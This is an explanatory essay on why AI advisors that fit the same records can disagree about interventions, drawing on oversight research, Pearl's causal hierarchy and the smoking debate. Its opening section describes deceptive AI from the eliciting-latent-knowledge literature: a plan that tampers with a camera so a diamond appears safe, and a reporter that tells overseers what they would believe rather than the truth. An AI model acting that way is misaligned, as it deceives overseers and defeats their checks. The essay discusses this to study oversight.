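# When AI advisors agree on observed data but disagree about interventions

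## What an overseer learns by checking predictions

People who consult an AI system about a decision usually want to know what will happen if they do nothing and what would happen if they acted. A hospital might ask a model which of its patients will probably die within a year, and then whether a certain drug would save them. The hospital can check the first answer against its records. The records are much less help with the second, because they contain only what happened to patients under the treatments their doctors chose. Two AI systems can fit the same records equally well and still give opposite advice about the drug.

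An advisor here is an AI system or other model that a decision maker uses to predict what will happen and what an action would cause. The overseer is the person or institution that must decide which advisor to trust, and that can check only some of the advisor's claims. An observational prediction is about data that arise when nobody changes how the system runs. An interventional claim is about what would happen if someone set a variable or changed a policy. The overseer usually checks only observational predictions, by scoring them against recorded data, preferably data held out from the advisor's training. But to choose an action, the overseer needs an interventional claim.

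### Why overseers rely on predictions

An overseer who could follow an advisor's reasoning could look for the mistake in it. AI researchers expect following that reasoning to get harder. They call the general problem scalable oversight, which a 2022 definition quoted in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes as supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires. The same paper found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods in production. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) describes software teams in which an AI agent may predict the consequences of a decision better than any engineer, but the decision still belongs to the people who answer for its costs and risks.

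The overseer is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, an arrangement researchers call consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that experiments have found judges less accurate under consultancy than when two models argue for opposing answers, at least where the experimenters gave the consultant the wrong answer to defend half the time. With human consultants, many errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. A second advisor can bring that evidence out, but it is less clear what a second advisor adds when both advisors accept all the same evidence and disagree only about an action.

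People can often judge a predicted outcome without understanding how a machine would bring it about, but a bad outcome can look the same as a good one in the prediction. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an imaginary vault in which an AI system guards a diamond. A predictor takes in the camera feed and a possible sequence of actions, and produces the video that the camera would then record. Humans cannot follow the actions, but they can check whether the diamond still appears to be there in the predicted video. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or tampers with the camera, produces an equally reassuring video.

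One remedy is to train a second component, a reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is really in the room. The trainers can supply correct answers only for situations simple enough for people to understand. Christiano and colleagues point out that, in those situations, a reporter that translates the predictor's own information into human terms would score the same as one that works out what a human would believe after watching the video. The two would give different answers once a plan is good enough to fool a human.

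Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on an agent's behaviour can be certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct. In their example, a weather reporter sees measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind and must answer questions about sunshine. Its developers did not measure sunshine either, so they cannot reward an answer for matching the facts. The theorem does not establish how often training would produce a dishonest agent, and it does not cover methods that examine a system's internal workings.

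The vault and the weather reporter involve facts hidden from the overseer. Disputes about actions are similar, but the missing fact is the result of an action nobody has taken yet.

### Seeing and doing

Researchers state the difference exactly with a structural causal model, a set of equations that determine each variable from its causes and from unobserved factors. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines such a model as a set of observed variables, a set of background variables that the model leaves unexplained, a probability distribution over the background variables, and one equation for each observed variable. Drawing the background variables at random and solving the equations gives the observational distribution, which is the probability of everything an overseer could record.

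The same model also gives the results of actions. To set X to the value x, we replace the equation for X with X = x, leave the other equations and the background probabilities unchanged, and solve again. This replacement is written do(x), and P(y | do(x)) is the probability of the outcome y after it. By contrast, the ordinary conditional probability P(y | x) is the share of y among the records in which X happened to equal x.

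Bareinboim and colleagues use two dice to show how much the probability of an outcome given an observation can differ from its probability under an intervention. Let X be the sum of the dice and Y their difference. The difference is zero with probability 1/6. If an observer learns that the sum is 2, both dice must have come up one, so P(Y=0 | X=2) = 1. If someone instead writes down 2 as the sum regardless of what the dice show, the dice don't change, so P(Y=0 | do(X=2)) is still 1/6.

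Leaving the other equations alone is a substantive assumption. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, call it autonomy, and note that it can fail, for instance when receiving a treatment changes how a patient behaves or how the outcome gets measured. (The Lucas critique in economics concerns failures of this sort, in which people change their behaviour because a policy has changed.)

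Even when autonomy holds, records can mislead because of a confounder, a common cause of the action and the outcome. A confounder can make the two correlate even if the action has no effect on the outcome. Wang and colleagues give the example of a job-training programme. Motivated people are more likely to enrol, and more likely to find work whether or not they enrol. If graduates of the programme are more likely to have jobs than other people, some or all of the gap may be due to motivation.

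Randomizing the action removes this problem. If a coin decides who enrols, the coin replaces the equation that used to determine enrolment, so motivation no longer affects who enrols. The two groups are then alike on average in motivation and everything else that precedes the programme, including factors nobody has thought to measure. The difference between their average outcomes is the average effect of the programme, which Lewbel (2018) writes as E(Y | X=1) − E(Y | X=0) in *The Identification Zoo*.

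### Two coins that always match

Suppose an overseer has a long record of two coins, X and Y, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Each comes up heads half the time, and they always match. Three advisors explain the record differently:

- X is a fair toss, and some mechanism sets Y equal to X.
- Y is a fair toss, and some mechanism sets X equal to Y.
- A third, hidden coin is a fair toss, and both X and Y copy it.

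Each of the three models gives probability 1/2 to two heads, 1/2 to two tails and zero to a mismatch. They are therefore observationally equivalent, meaning that they give every observable event the same probability. But they make different predictions about what happens if somebody turns a coin over by hand.

| Model | Heads on Y after forcing heads on X | Heads on X after forcing heads on Y |
|---|---|---|
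| X causes Y | 1 | 1/2 |
| Y causes X | 1/2 | 1 |
| Hidden cause sets both | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The entries follow from replacing the equation for X with X = 1. In the first model, Y copies X, so setting X to heads makes Y heads, and P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 1. In the second, the equation for Y does not contain X, so Y remains a fair toss. In the third, Y still copies the hidden coin.

A longer record does not help the overseer tell the models apart. Any particular sequence of n matching pairs has probability (1/2)ⁿ under all three models, so an overseer who starts by giving each model a one-third chance will still do so after a million pairs. Testing the models on held-out pairs does not help either, because those pairs come from the same distribution.

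Forcing X can separate the first model from the other two. If the overseer forces heads on X and Y comes up tails, the first model is ruled out. If Y comes up heads, the first model gains some support, since that result had only an even chance under the other two. Ten matches in ten forced trials would have a probability of 1 in 1,024 under either rival, and would raise the first model's probability from one third to about 99.8 per cent. But no number of trials on X can separate the second model from the third, because under both, Y is a fair toss whatever anyone does to X. The overseer would have to force Y to separate them. An overseer who only ever needs to decide about X can leave that question open.

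A fourth possible source of the correlation is selection, where the chance that a case gets recorded depends on both variables. Selection can also spoil the experiment itself. *Distinguishability of causal structures under latent confounding and selection* (Carey, Ansanelli and colleagues, 2025) analyses a case that fits the coins. If two fair coins are unconnected but a clerk writes down only the tosses that match, the record is the same as before. If the overseer now forces X while the clerk keeps discarding mismatches, Y will match X in every recorded trial, and the experiment will seem to confirm that X causes Y. The overseer has to count every trial, including the ones that would normally go unrecorded.

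The ambiguity is general, and perfectly matching coins are just an extreme case. *Estimating Causal Direction and Confounding of Two Discrete Variables* (2016) explains that any joint distribution of X and Y can be written as P(X)P(Y | X) or as P(Y)P(X | Y), and that a hidden common cause can also reproduce it. *Causal inference via algebraic geometry* (2015) shows how to remove a causal arrow between two binary variables without changing the record. If A depends on B, and B depends on hidden factors, substituting the formula for B into the formula for A makes A depend on the hidden factors alone.

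Continuous quantities can behave the same way. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014) treats the case of a straight-line relationship with normally distributed noise. Let X have mean 0 and variance 1, and let Y equal X plus independent noise of variance 1. A model in which Y causes X produces exactly the same data if Y has mean 0 and variance 2, and X equals half of Y plus independent noise of variance 1/2. Setting X to 10 moves the average of Y to 10 in the first model and leaves it at 0 in the second. With stronger assumptions, for example about the form of the equations, an overseer can sometimes infer the direction from observational data, but the inference depends on those assumptions being correct.

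Nor does the absence of a correlation show that an action would do nothing. In another example from Bareinboim and colleagues, treatment and recovery are statistically independent, and half of all patients recover. One model has treatment making no difference. In the other, there is a group, a quarter of all patients, whom the treatment would cure but who never receive it, so the cure never appears in the records. Treating everyone would leave the recovery rate at 1/2 according to the first model and raise it to 3/4 according to the second. (A result called the causal hierarchy theorem shows that observational data alone never settle every question about interventions.)

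### Too little data and the wrong kind of data

When an overseer's record is inconclusive, a longer one sometimes helps. Suppose the question were whether the coins match always or only 99 per cent of the time. Ten matches in a row would prove little, since coins that match 99 per cent of the time would produce such a run about 90 per cent of the time. A thousand matches in a row would practically settle it. But when the question is whether X causes Y, a thousand pairs don't help the overseer answer it any more than ten do.

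The economist Tjalling Koopmans drew this distinction in a classic article. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, asked readers to imagine an unlimited supply of observations, so that sampling error disappears, and then asked what would still be unknown. His first example is a market in which price p and quantity q settle where demand meets supply:

q + αp + ε = u (demand)

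q + γp + η = v (supply)

The terms u and v are unobserved shifts in the two curves. In economic theory, α is positive, so buyers want less at higher prices, and γ is negative, so sellers offer more.

Koopmans then introduces a prankster who knows the true equations. The prankster adds two thirds of the demand equation to one third of the supply equation and presents the result as demand. He then adds two fifths of the demand equation to three fifths of the supply equation and presents that as supply. Every observation that satisfies the true equations also satisfies the false ones. As long as the coefficients in the false equations have the expected signs, no statistical analysis of any number of observations can detect the deception.

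The deceit matters when someone acts on the advice. If α is 1 and γ is −1, the false demand equation has a price coefficient of 1/3. If a government fixes the price three units higher, buyers will want three units less, but the false equation predicts a fall of only one. An advisor that reached the false equation by honest mistake would pass the same checks and give the same bad advice.

The market data do not identify the causal effect. A causal quantity is identified when the observed data and the stated assumptions together leave only one possible value for it. For P(y | do(x)), this means that any two models that satisfy the assumptions and agree on the observational distribution must also agree on P(y | do(x)). Lewbel notes that identification comes before estimation, because no method can be relied on to approach the true value of an unidentified quantity as the data grow.

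Identification does not always require an experiment. In his second example, Koopmans adds rainfall, which affects the supply of a crop but does not appear in the demand equation. Any blend of the two equations would then contain rainfall, so it could not pass for the demand equation. With enough data, we can therefore find the true demand equation, provided that rainfall really does affect supply. The supply equation remains as uncertain as before. This argument assumes that rainfall does not shift demand directly, which we cannot confirm from the price, quantity and rainfall records. Lewbel insists that identification always requires some kind of model, even in a pure experiment.

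When two advisors fit the same records but disagree about an action, the overseer has to ask what test would settle the dispute and whether it can be run. Turning one coin over and looking at the other takes a few seconds, but a central bank cannot rerun last year with a different interest rate.

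## A drug that looks helpful in the records

An overseer can settle some disputes about actions without an experiment, by finding out one more fact about how the records arose. Bareinboim and colleagues describe an invented disease with a drug X, survival Y and a symptom Z, which is high blood pressure. Their model fixes the probability of every combination of the three. In a million patients, the numbers would be:

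| Symptom | Drug | Survived | Died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 213,750 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 16,625 | 7,125 |
| No | Yes | 1,250 | 75,000 |
| No | No | 210,375 | 475,875 |

Of the 290,000 patients who took the drug, 215,000 survived, so P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.741. Of the 710,000 who did not take it, 227,000 survived, so P(Y=1 | X=0) = 0.320. Any model that predicts survival well will predict a higher survival rate for patients on the drug. The hospital wants to know whether it should give the drug to everyone.

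### Two advisors with the same table

According to advisor A, doctors check a patient's blood pressure before deciding whether to prescribe the drug, and once we know the blood pressure, nothing else connects the prescription with the patient's chances. According to advisor B, the drug comes first and raises blood pressure in many people who take it, and no hidden factor influences more than one of the three variables.

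Both accounts reproduce the table. Advisor A starts with 237,500 patients who have the symptom and 762,500 who don't, and has doctors prescribe the drug to 90 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second. Advisor B starts with 290,000 patients who take the drug and 710,000 who don't, and has the symptom appear in 73.7 per cent of those who take it and 3.3 per cent of those who don't. Either way, the patients end up in the same four groups, one for each row of the table. Both advisors then apply the same survival rates: 100 per cent in the first row, 70 per cent in the second, 1.6 per cent in the third and 30.7 per cent in the fourth. All eight cells match, because

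P(z) P(x | z) P(y | x, z) = P(x) P(z | x) P(y | x, z).

To predict what would happen if everyone took the drug, advisor A uses the back-door formula:

P(Y=1 | do(x)) = Σ P(Y=1 | x, z) P(z), summed over the values of z.

The formula averages the survival rates of treated patients with and without the symptom, weighted by how common the symptom is in the whole population, where P(Z=1) = 0.2375.

P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 1.000 × 0.2375 + 0.0164 × 0.7625 = 0.25

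P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) = 0.700 × 0.2375 + 0.3066 × 0.7625 = 0.40

So advisor A estimates that the drug lowers survival by 15 percentage points. In advisor B's model, nothing influences both the drug and survival, so P(y | do(x)) equals P(y | x), and the drug raises survival by 42 points.

The advisors use identical survival rates and differ only in how they weight them. In A's model, giving everyone the drug leaves the share of patients with high blood pressure at 23.75 per cent. In B's model, it raises that share to 73.7 per cent, and patients with high blood pressure do well. This would be unusual for a drug, but the table contains no evidence against it.

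The back-door formula is valid when none of the variables we average over is an effect of the action and together they block every back-door path. A back-door path is a chain of causes that links the action to the outcome through an arrow pointing into the action. Each group must also include both treated and untreated patients, or we can't calculate one of its survival rates. If B is right about the order of events, the symptom is an effect of the drug, so the formula isn't valid here and A's calculation removes part of the drug's effect.

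Dates in the patients' files could therefore show which advisor is wrong. If the high blood pressure began before the prescription, the drug can't have caused it, and B is wrong. If it began afterwards, it can't have guided the doctors, and A is wrong. The overseer needs the date the high blood pressure began, which may be years before a nurse first measured it. These dates can separate the two models, despite being observational data, because the models are observationally equivalent only over the three recorded variables, which don't include the date. Ruling out one advisor wouldn't prove the other right about everything, because each also made a claim about hidden causes.

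In the invented model, advisor A is right. A quarter of the patients have an unrecorded natural resistance to the disease. Resistant patients always survive if they take the drug and survive 70 per cent of the time without it. Everyone else dies if they take the drug and has a 30 per cent chance of surviving without it. Ninety-five per cent of resistant patients have high blood pressure and nobody else does, so the doctors mostly treat the people the drug helps when they prescribe for the symptom. Advisor A gets the right answer without knowing about resistance, because resistance affects the prescription only through the symptom.

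Under present practice, 44.2 per cent of patients survive. Giving everyone the drug would reduce survival to 25 per cent, and banning the drug would reduce it to 40 per cent. Advisor A's numbers also imply that 47.1 per cent would survive if doctors treated every patient with the symptom and nobody else.

### Bounds without assumptions

Suppose the overseer has no dates and accepts neither advisor's claim about hidden causes. The records still limit what the drug could do, because they show how each patient fared either with the drug or without it. Of all patients, 29 per cent took the drug, and 21.5 per cent took it and survived. We don't know how the other 71 per cent would have fared with it. If they would all have died, P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is 0.215, and if they would all have survived, it is 0.215 + 0.71 = 0.925.

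The same reasoning applies to withholding the drug. Patients who went without it and survived make up 22.7 per cent of the total, and the missing outcomes belong to the 29 per cent who took it. So P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) lies between 0.227 and 0.517. The effect is smallest when we combine the lowest value under treatment with the highest value without it, and largest in the opposite case:

0.215 − 0.517 = −0.302

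0.925 − 0.227 = +0.698

These are the no-assumption bounds. Advisor A's −0.15 and advisor B's +0.42 both lie well inside them.

The interval has width one for any drug and any set of records, because the uncertainty about treating everyone equals the share of patients who went untreated, the uncertainty about treating nobody equals the share who were treated, and the two shares add up to one. The interval also always includes zero. Its lower end is minus the share of patients who either took the drug and died or went without it and survived, so it can't be above zero. Its upper end is the share who either took the drug and survived or went without it and died, so it can't be below zero. More simply, no set of records can rule out that the drug has no effect, since each patient might have been going to live or die regardless of the drug, and hidden factors might have determined who took it.

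A larger hospital database would let us estimate the two ends of the interval more precisely, but it wouldn't bring them closer together. Sorting patients by symptom doesn't help either, even if we know the symptom came first. Among patients with high blood pressure, the effect lies between −0.07 and +0.93, and among the rest, between −0.37 and +0.63. Averaging the two intervals, weighted by group size, gives −0.30 to +0.70 again.

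The bounds still rule out an advisor who claims that the drug would raise survival by 80 points. An overseer who cares about only one of the two actions can also sometimes learn a lot from them. If a hospital has given a drug to 99 per cent of its patients, its records determine survival under universal treatment to within one percentage point, but they provide very little information about survival if the drug were withheld from everyone.

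To narrow the interval for the effect itself, the overseer has to assume something. If the drug never kills a patient who would otherwise have lived, the effect can't be negative, so it lies between 0 and +0.70. Many people would find that assumption reasonable for an approved drug. Here it is false, and the narrower interval excludes the true effect of −0.15. (A less drastic approach is sensitivity analysis, which asks how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain a correlation away.)

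### The causal hierarchy theorem

The drug example is one case of a general result. Bareinboim and colleagues, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, divide the content of a structural causal model into three layers. The observational layer is the probability distribution of the observed data, and the interventional layer contains the results of every possible do-operation. The counterfactual layer contains joint probabilities for what would happen to the same individual under different actions, such as the probability that a patient would live with the drug and die without it.

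A higher layer collapses to a lower one, relative to a given model, if every model that has the same observed variables and matches the given model on the whole lower layer also matches it on the whole higher layer. If the interventional layer collapsed to the observational layer, anyone could work out the result of every action from perfect records.

The causal hierarchy theorem states that the models for which any such collapse occurs form a set of measure zero. It covers models with no causal loops and finitely many observed variables, each taking finitely many values. Bareinboim and colleagues treat models with the same counterfactual layer as a single model, which they represent as a point in a convex subset of [0, 1]ᴷ for some whole number K. "Measure" means ordinary volume in that space (Lebesgue measure).

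"Almost all models" means all of them except a set with no volume, just as a line drawn on a square has no area. A model picked at random from any smooth distribution has a collapse with probability zero. But volume is a poor guide to which systems people meet, because engineers build deterministic machines on purpose and some of the exceptions are very simple. For example, one coin in the previous section always copies another, so an experiment also settles what would have happened on any single toss.

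The proof has two parts. In the first, Bareinboim and colleagues show that the interventional layer never collapses to the observational one. If some variable in the original model depends on another, they build a rival model in which a single hidden factor fixes all the observed variables at once. For the drug, the rival would divide patients into seven types, one for each non-empty cell of the table. One type, 21.4 per cent of the population, has high blood pressure, takes the drug and survives. Another has normal blood pressure, takes the drug and dies. The proportions reproduce the table exactly, but forcing a patient to take the drug changes nothing else about them, so the drug's effect is zero. If no variable in the original model depends on another, the rival adds an effect that never shows in the records, like the treatment in the previous section that would have cured only people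 who never received it.

The second part of the proof concerns experiments and counterfactuals. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) gives a small example. In one model, half the patients survive with or without treatment and the other half die with or without it. The example then changes a small share ε of the population from each half, so that those from the first half survive only if treated and those from the second half survive only if untreated. In a trial, half the patients in each arm would still survive, so the results would not reveal the change. But treatment now kills a share ε of the population and saves another share ε, whereas before it made no difference to anyone's survival. Bareinboim and colleagues show that such a small exchange is possible in every model where chance plays some part in how the variables respond, and that models without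 this property have no volume.

The theorem holds regardless of computing power. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (2024) restates it for causal models whose equations are neural networks. Even when such a model matches the observations perfectly, the effects of interventions remain undetermined.

Records can sometimes be used to answer causal questions. A collapse would mean that the lower layer settles every question in the higher one, so without a collapse we know only that at least one question stays open. The hospital that treats 99 per cent of its patients can nearly answer one interventional question from its records alone.

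The theorem also concerns data without assumptions. Once everyone accepts a causal graph, which is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, many effects become identified. If no hidden factor influences two of the observed variables, and every combination of values occurs, the graph and the records together determine the result of every action. If there are hidden common causes, the answer depends on where they are. Pearl's do-calculus consists of three rules for exchanging, adding and removing observations and interventions, and researchers have proved it complete: the graph and the data identify an effect exactly when some sequence of these rules turns it into an expression that the data can supply. (The front-door formula, which can work even when a hidden factor influences both action and outcome, is one product of these rules.)

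Advisors can agree on a causal graph and still disagree about the effect of an intervention. Suppose they agree that an action affects an outcome and that a hidden factor influences both. Bareinboim and colleagues give two models with this graph and the same records. Taking the action gives a good outcome with probability 5/8 in one model and 1/4 in the other.

### Assumptions that data cannot verify

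Since the advice depends so heavily on assumptions, an overseer would like to test them. Advisor A's assumption that nothing hidden links prescription and survival can't be confirmed from the three recorded variables, because the model with seven types of patient violates it and fits the records just as well. Ibeling and Icard ask what would change if the overseer could also use experiments, with no limit on their number.

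Under a generous definition, a hypothesis is verifiable if there is a series of statistical tests, for larger and larger samples, that meets two conditions. When the hypothesis is false, the probability of wrongly accepting it stays below some fixed limit at every sample size. When it is true, the probability of accepting it approaches one as the sample grows. The hypothesis that two variables are dependent is verifiable in this sense, because any real dependence eventually shows up as the sample grows, but the hypothesis that they are exactly independent is not, because no sample is large enough to rule out a very weak dependence.

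Verifiable hypotheses correspond to open sets of probability distributions, meaning that if a distribution satisfies the hypothesis, so do all distributions close enough to it. Ibeling and Icard extend this correspondence to an imaginary learner who sees a result from every conceivable experiment at every step. In their topological hierarchy theorem, they prove that the sets of experimental results that would determine every counterfactual are meager, meaning too thin to contain any open region. So no assumption strong enough to derive all counterfactuals from records and experiments can be verified, even by experiment. Knowing the time order of all the variables doesn't change this.

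If, for example, exactly 100 per cent of patients survive with a drug and none survive without it, we know that the drug saved each patient who took it. But no finite trial can distinguish a survival rate of 100 per cent from one of 99.99 per cent. This hardly matters to a doctor, since at 99.99 per cent the drug still saved nearly every patient who took it. The theorem is about exact knowledge of all counterfactuals, and doesn't rule out confident approximate answers about some of them. An assumption can also be refutable even if it can't be verified. A single death among patients who took the drug would refute the assumption that it saves everyone who takes it.

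The theorems show that records leave questions open, but they don't measure how much is missing. Emadi (2026), in *The Causal Description Gap*, measures this by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce the missing answers from the answers we already have. One construction enlarges the example of the matching coins. A fair coin sets a root variable to on or off, and 100 switches copy the root. Each of 100 lamps is on if the root is on and every switch wired to it is on. Nobody knows the wiring. If nobody intervenes, all 201 variables are always on together or off together, so one sentence can describe the entire observational distribution. But turning off a switch by hand also turns off every lamp wired to it, while the other lamps still follow the root. Each of the 100 × 100 possible wires may be present or absent, so describing what every such action would do takes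 about 10,000 bits for most wirings.

In this family, the missing information grows with the square of the number of variables. With 100 switches, even a learner with unlimited observations can only guess which of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ wirings is correct. But turning off each switch in turn reveals the whole wiring, so 100 experiments are enough if each is repeated until its results are clear. No strategy can guarantee success with fewer.

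Emadi designed this system to be hard, and realistic assumptions shrink the gap. Two common ones are positivity, which requires every combination of values to occur sometimes, and faithfulness, which requires every statistical independence in the data to come from the structure of the graph. With both, and with no hidden common causes, the worst case for 201 variables falls from 10,000 bits to roughly 1,250. If the overseer also knows the graph, the gap shrinks to a constant that doesn't grow with the number of variables. Hidden common causes can widen the gap again even when the graph is known, though in Emadi's example it then grows only in proportion to the number of variables.

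### What would have happened to one patient

Suppose a patient with the disease died without taking the drug, and his family asks whether it would have saved him. The probability that it would have is P(Y_{X=1}=1 | X=0, Y=0), where Y_{X=1} is his outcome if he had taken the drug. As *From Probability to Counterfactuals* (2024) explains, this expression combines two versions of the system, the original in which he died and a modified version in which he takes the drug. An interventional claim involves only one version at a time.

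Someone who knew the whole model could calculate the probability that the drug would have saved this patient. First they would find which hidden factors are compatible with what happened and how probable each is. Then they would replace the equation for the drug with X = 1, keep the hidden factors the same, and recalculate survival. In a million patients, 483,000 died untreated. The drug would have saved only the 10,500 of them who were resistant, so the probability that it would have saved this patient is 2.2 per cent. Bareinboim and colleagues do the same calculation for the 227,000 who survived untreated and find that about 89 per cent would have died if they had taken the drug.

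No experiment can measure this probability directly, because a patient who has died untreated can't go back and take the drug. But a trial combined with the records can put limits on it. Suppose a trial in the same population shows that 25 per cent of patients survive when everyone takes the drug, which is 250,000 in a million. The records show that 215,000 of these took it anyway and lived, so the other 35,000 must be among the untreated patients. Anywhere from none to all of those 35,000 could have died without the drug, so the probability the family asked about is between zero and 7.2 per cent.

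If the trial also reported results by symptom, it would show that every patient with high blood pressure survives on the drug. So the drug would have saved all 7,125 patients who had high blood pressure and died untreated. Another 11,250 untreated patients, without high blood pressure, would have survived on the drug, but we still don't know how many of them died. The range narrows to between 1.5 and 3.8 per cent, which would be precise enough for most families.

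At other times a trial leaves the question completely open. In another example from Bareinboim and colleagues, half the patients in each arm of a trial survive, and a patient called S took the treatment and died. Two models make the same predictions for every observation and every experiment but differ about what would have happened to S without the treatment. In the first, treatment makes no difference to anyone, so S would have died anyway. In the second, treatment saves half of all patients and kills the other half, so S would certainly have lived.

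De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, gives a version with doses. In a trial, the average health score is 7.8 at dose 4 and 9.7 at dose 6, and scores are normally distributed with the same spread at both doses. Alice received dose 4 and scored 5, well below average. If patients keep their rank when the dose changes, she would have scored 6.9 at dose 6. If the ranks reverse, so that patients who do worst at one dose do best at the other, she would have scored 12.6. The trial supports both assumptions equally, though keeping ranks may seem more natural. De Lara concludes that a modeller who answers such questions about Alice has chosen an assumption, and should state it separately from the parts of the model that experiments can test.

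Experiments can estimate some quantities in the counterfactual layer. One that *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places there is the effect of treatment on the treated, which compares what happened to people who chose a treatment with what would have happened to the same people without it. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example in which patients choose between a human doctor and an AI system. When patients choose for themselves, 90 per cent of those who pick the AI survive, against 80 per cent of those who pick the human. If patients were assigned at random, about 89 per cent would survive with the AI and 94 per cent with the human. But each group does better with the option it would not have chosen. Survival rises from 80 to 85 per cent when patients inclined to choose the human get the AI, and from 90 to 98 per cent when those inclined to choose the AI get the human. Giving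 all patients the option they would not have picked keeps 95 per cent alive, more than assigning everyone to the AI or everyone to the human.

Researchers could find this out in a trial by asking patients which doctor they would choose, then assigning each patient a doctor at random. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) develops this kind of experiment for learning agents, which record the action they were about to take before randomizing. It works because patients can state their intention before treatment. The question about the patient who died depends on an outcome after treatment, when the other treatment is no longer available.

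The statistician Philip Dawid called untestable counterfactuals "metaphysical" and argued that causal analysis should do without them. De Lara replies that people need them to define harm, credit and fairness to individuals. Dawid has a good case when the task is choosing treatments. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) describes interventional questions as typically about the future and counterfactual ones as about events that have already occurred. An overseer who wants as many future patients as possible to survive needs to answer only interventional questions. Two advisors who agree about every experiment will recommend the same treatment to that overseer, whatever they believe about S. But they could give different advice to a regulator who thinks it worse for a drug to kill a patient than to fail to save one. In S's case, one advisor's model implies that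 the treatment kills nobody, while the other's implies that it kills half of the people who take it.

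## Smoking and lung cancer: a dispute settled without a randomized trial

In the 1950s the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher accepted that lung cancer was much more common among cigarette smokers than among non-smokers, but he thought an inherited trait might make people more likely both to smoke and to get the disease. Richard Doll, a physician, and Austin Bradford Hill, a statistician, had collected much of the evidence and concluded that smoking was a cause. The two sides would have given a government the same prediction about who would fall ill, but different predictions about what would happen if people stopped smoking.

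### The evidence both sides accepted

*Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) compared lung cancer patients in London hospitals with patients of the same sex and similar age who had diseases other than cancer. Only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer had never smoked regularly, versus 27 of the 649 men in the comparison group. The odds of being a smoker were about 14 times as high among the men with lung cancer. For a rare disease, this ratio is close to the relative risk (the risk among smokers divided by the risk among non-smokers). The estimate is imprecise because only two of the men with lung cancer were non-smokers.

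The risk also rose with the amount smoked. Doll and Hill roughly estimated that it was 6 times that of non-smokers for people who smoked about 3 cigarettes a day, 26 times for 20 a day and 65 times for 60 a day. Their estimate assumed that hospital patients without lung cancer smoked about as much as other Londoners.

The interviewers nearly always knew which patients had cancer, so they might have exaggerated those patients' smoking. Doll and Hill checked for this bias by looking at 209 patients whom the interviewers had wrongly believed to have lung cancer. The smoking habits recorded for these patients resembled those of the other patients without the disease.

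Researchers can avoid this problem by asking people about smoking first and then recording who dies. Burney (1959), then the US Surgeon General, gave lung cancer death rates from one such study: 7 per 100,000 for non-smokers, 47 for light smokers, 86 for moderate smokers and 166 for heavy smokers.

Doll and Hill ruled out the possibility that lung cancer caused smoking, because patients had started smoking before their symptoms appeared. They also wrote that they could not imagine a common cause that would make people smoke and then give them cancer 20 to 50 years later. In *Alleged Dangers of Cigarette-Smoking*, Fisher (1957) suggested that a person's genes could be such a cause.

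The next year, in his lecture *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics*, Fisher (1958) described the experiment that would settle the matter. Researchers would forbid a thousand teenagers from ever smoking and compel another thousand, chosen at random, to smoke at least thirty cigarettes a day. Nobody could do this, and he did not blame the investigators for not doing it. But he had read that nineteen studies agreed with Hill's findings, and he thought they had only repeated the same kind of evidence.

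Fisher (1958) also presented twin data in *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes*. Smoking habits differed clearly in 12 of 51 pairs of identical male twins and in 16 of 31 fraternal pairs. Critics replied that identical twins might copy each other more than fraternal twins do. Fisher (1958) answered in *Cancer and Smoking* with a second set of twins, most of them female. Among identical pairs, habits differed in 4 of 27 separated at or shortly after birth and in 5 of 26 who grew up together. These results are fair evidence that genes influence smoking, but no evidence that the same genes influence lung cancer, let alone strongly enough to explain the association between smoking and lung cancer.

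### How strong the hidden trait would have to be

In 1959 the American statistician Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues worked out a minimum strength for any such trait. Schield (1999), in *Simpson's Paradox and Cornfield's Conditions*, reprints their proof, which needs only a little algebra. Suppose smoking has no effect. Let p₁ be the share of smokers who have the trait and p₂ the share of non-smokers who have it. People with the trait get lung cancer with probability r₁ and people without it with the lower probability r₂, whether or not they smoke. The risks among smokers and non-smokers are then

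R₁ = p₁r₁ + (1 − p₁)r₂

R₂ = p₂r₁ + (1 − p₂)r₂

Multiplying the second equation by p₁, the first by p₂, and subtracting gives

p₁R₂ − p₂R₁ = (p₁ − p₂)r₂

The trait is more common among smokers, so the right-hand side can't be negative. It follows that

p₁/p₂ ≥ R₁/R₂

If smokers have nine times the risk of non-smokers, the trait must be at least nine times as common among smokers to explain the difference, so at most one non-smoker in nine could have it. Exactly nine times as common would be enough only if nobody without the trait got lung cancer.

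The trait must also multiply the risk of cancer by at least nine, since R₁ can't be higher than r₁ and R₂ can't be lower than r₂. A trait that only just met both requirements would still be too weak. If every smoker had the trait and it multiplied the risk by 20, it would have to be 15.5 times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality* (Zwahlen, 2009) gives a relative risk of about 60 for heavy smokers, so the trait would have to be at least 60 times as common among them as among non-smokers.

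Cornfield's proof covers a trait that people either have or lack. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, extended the reasoning to hidden factors of any kind and number. Let a be the number of times more common the hidden factor is among smokers, and b the number of times by which it multiplies the risk of disease. (If the factor has several levels, a is the largest ratio for any level, and b compares the levels with the highest and lowest risk.) Hidden factors can inflate the relative risk by at most

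ab / (a + b − 1)

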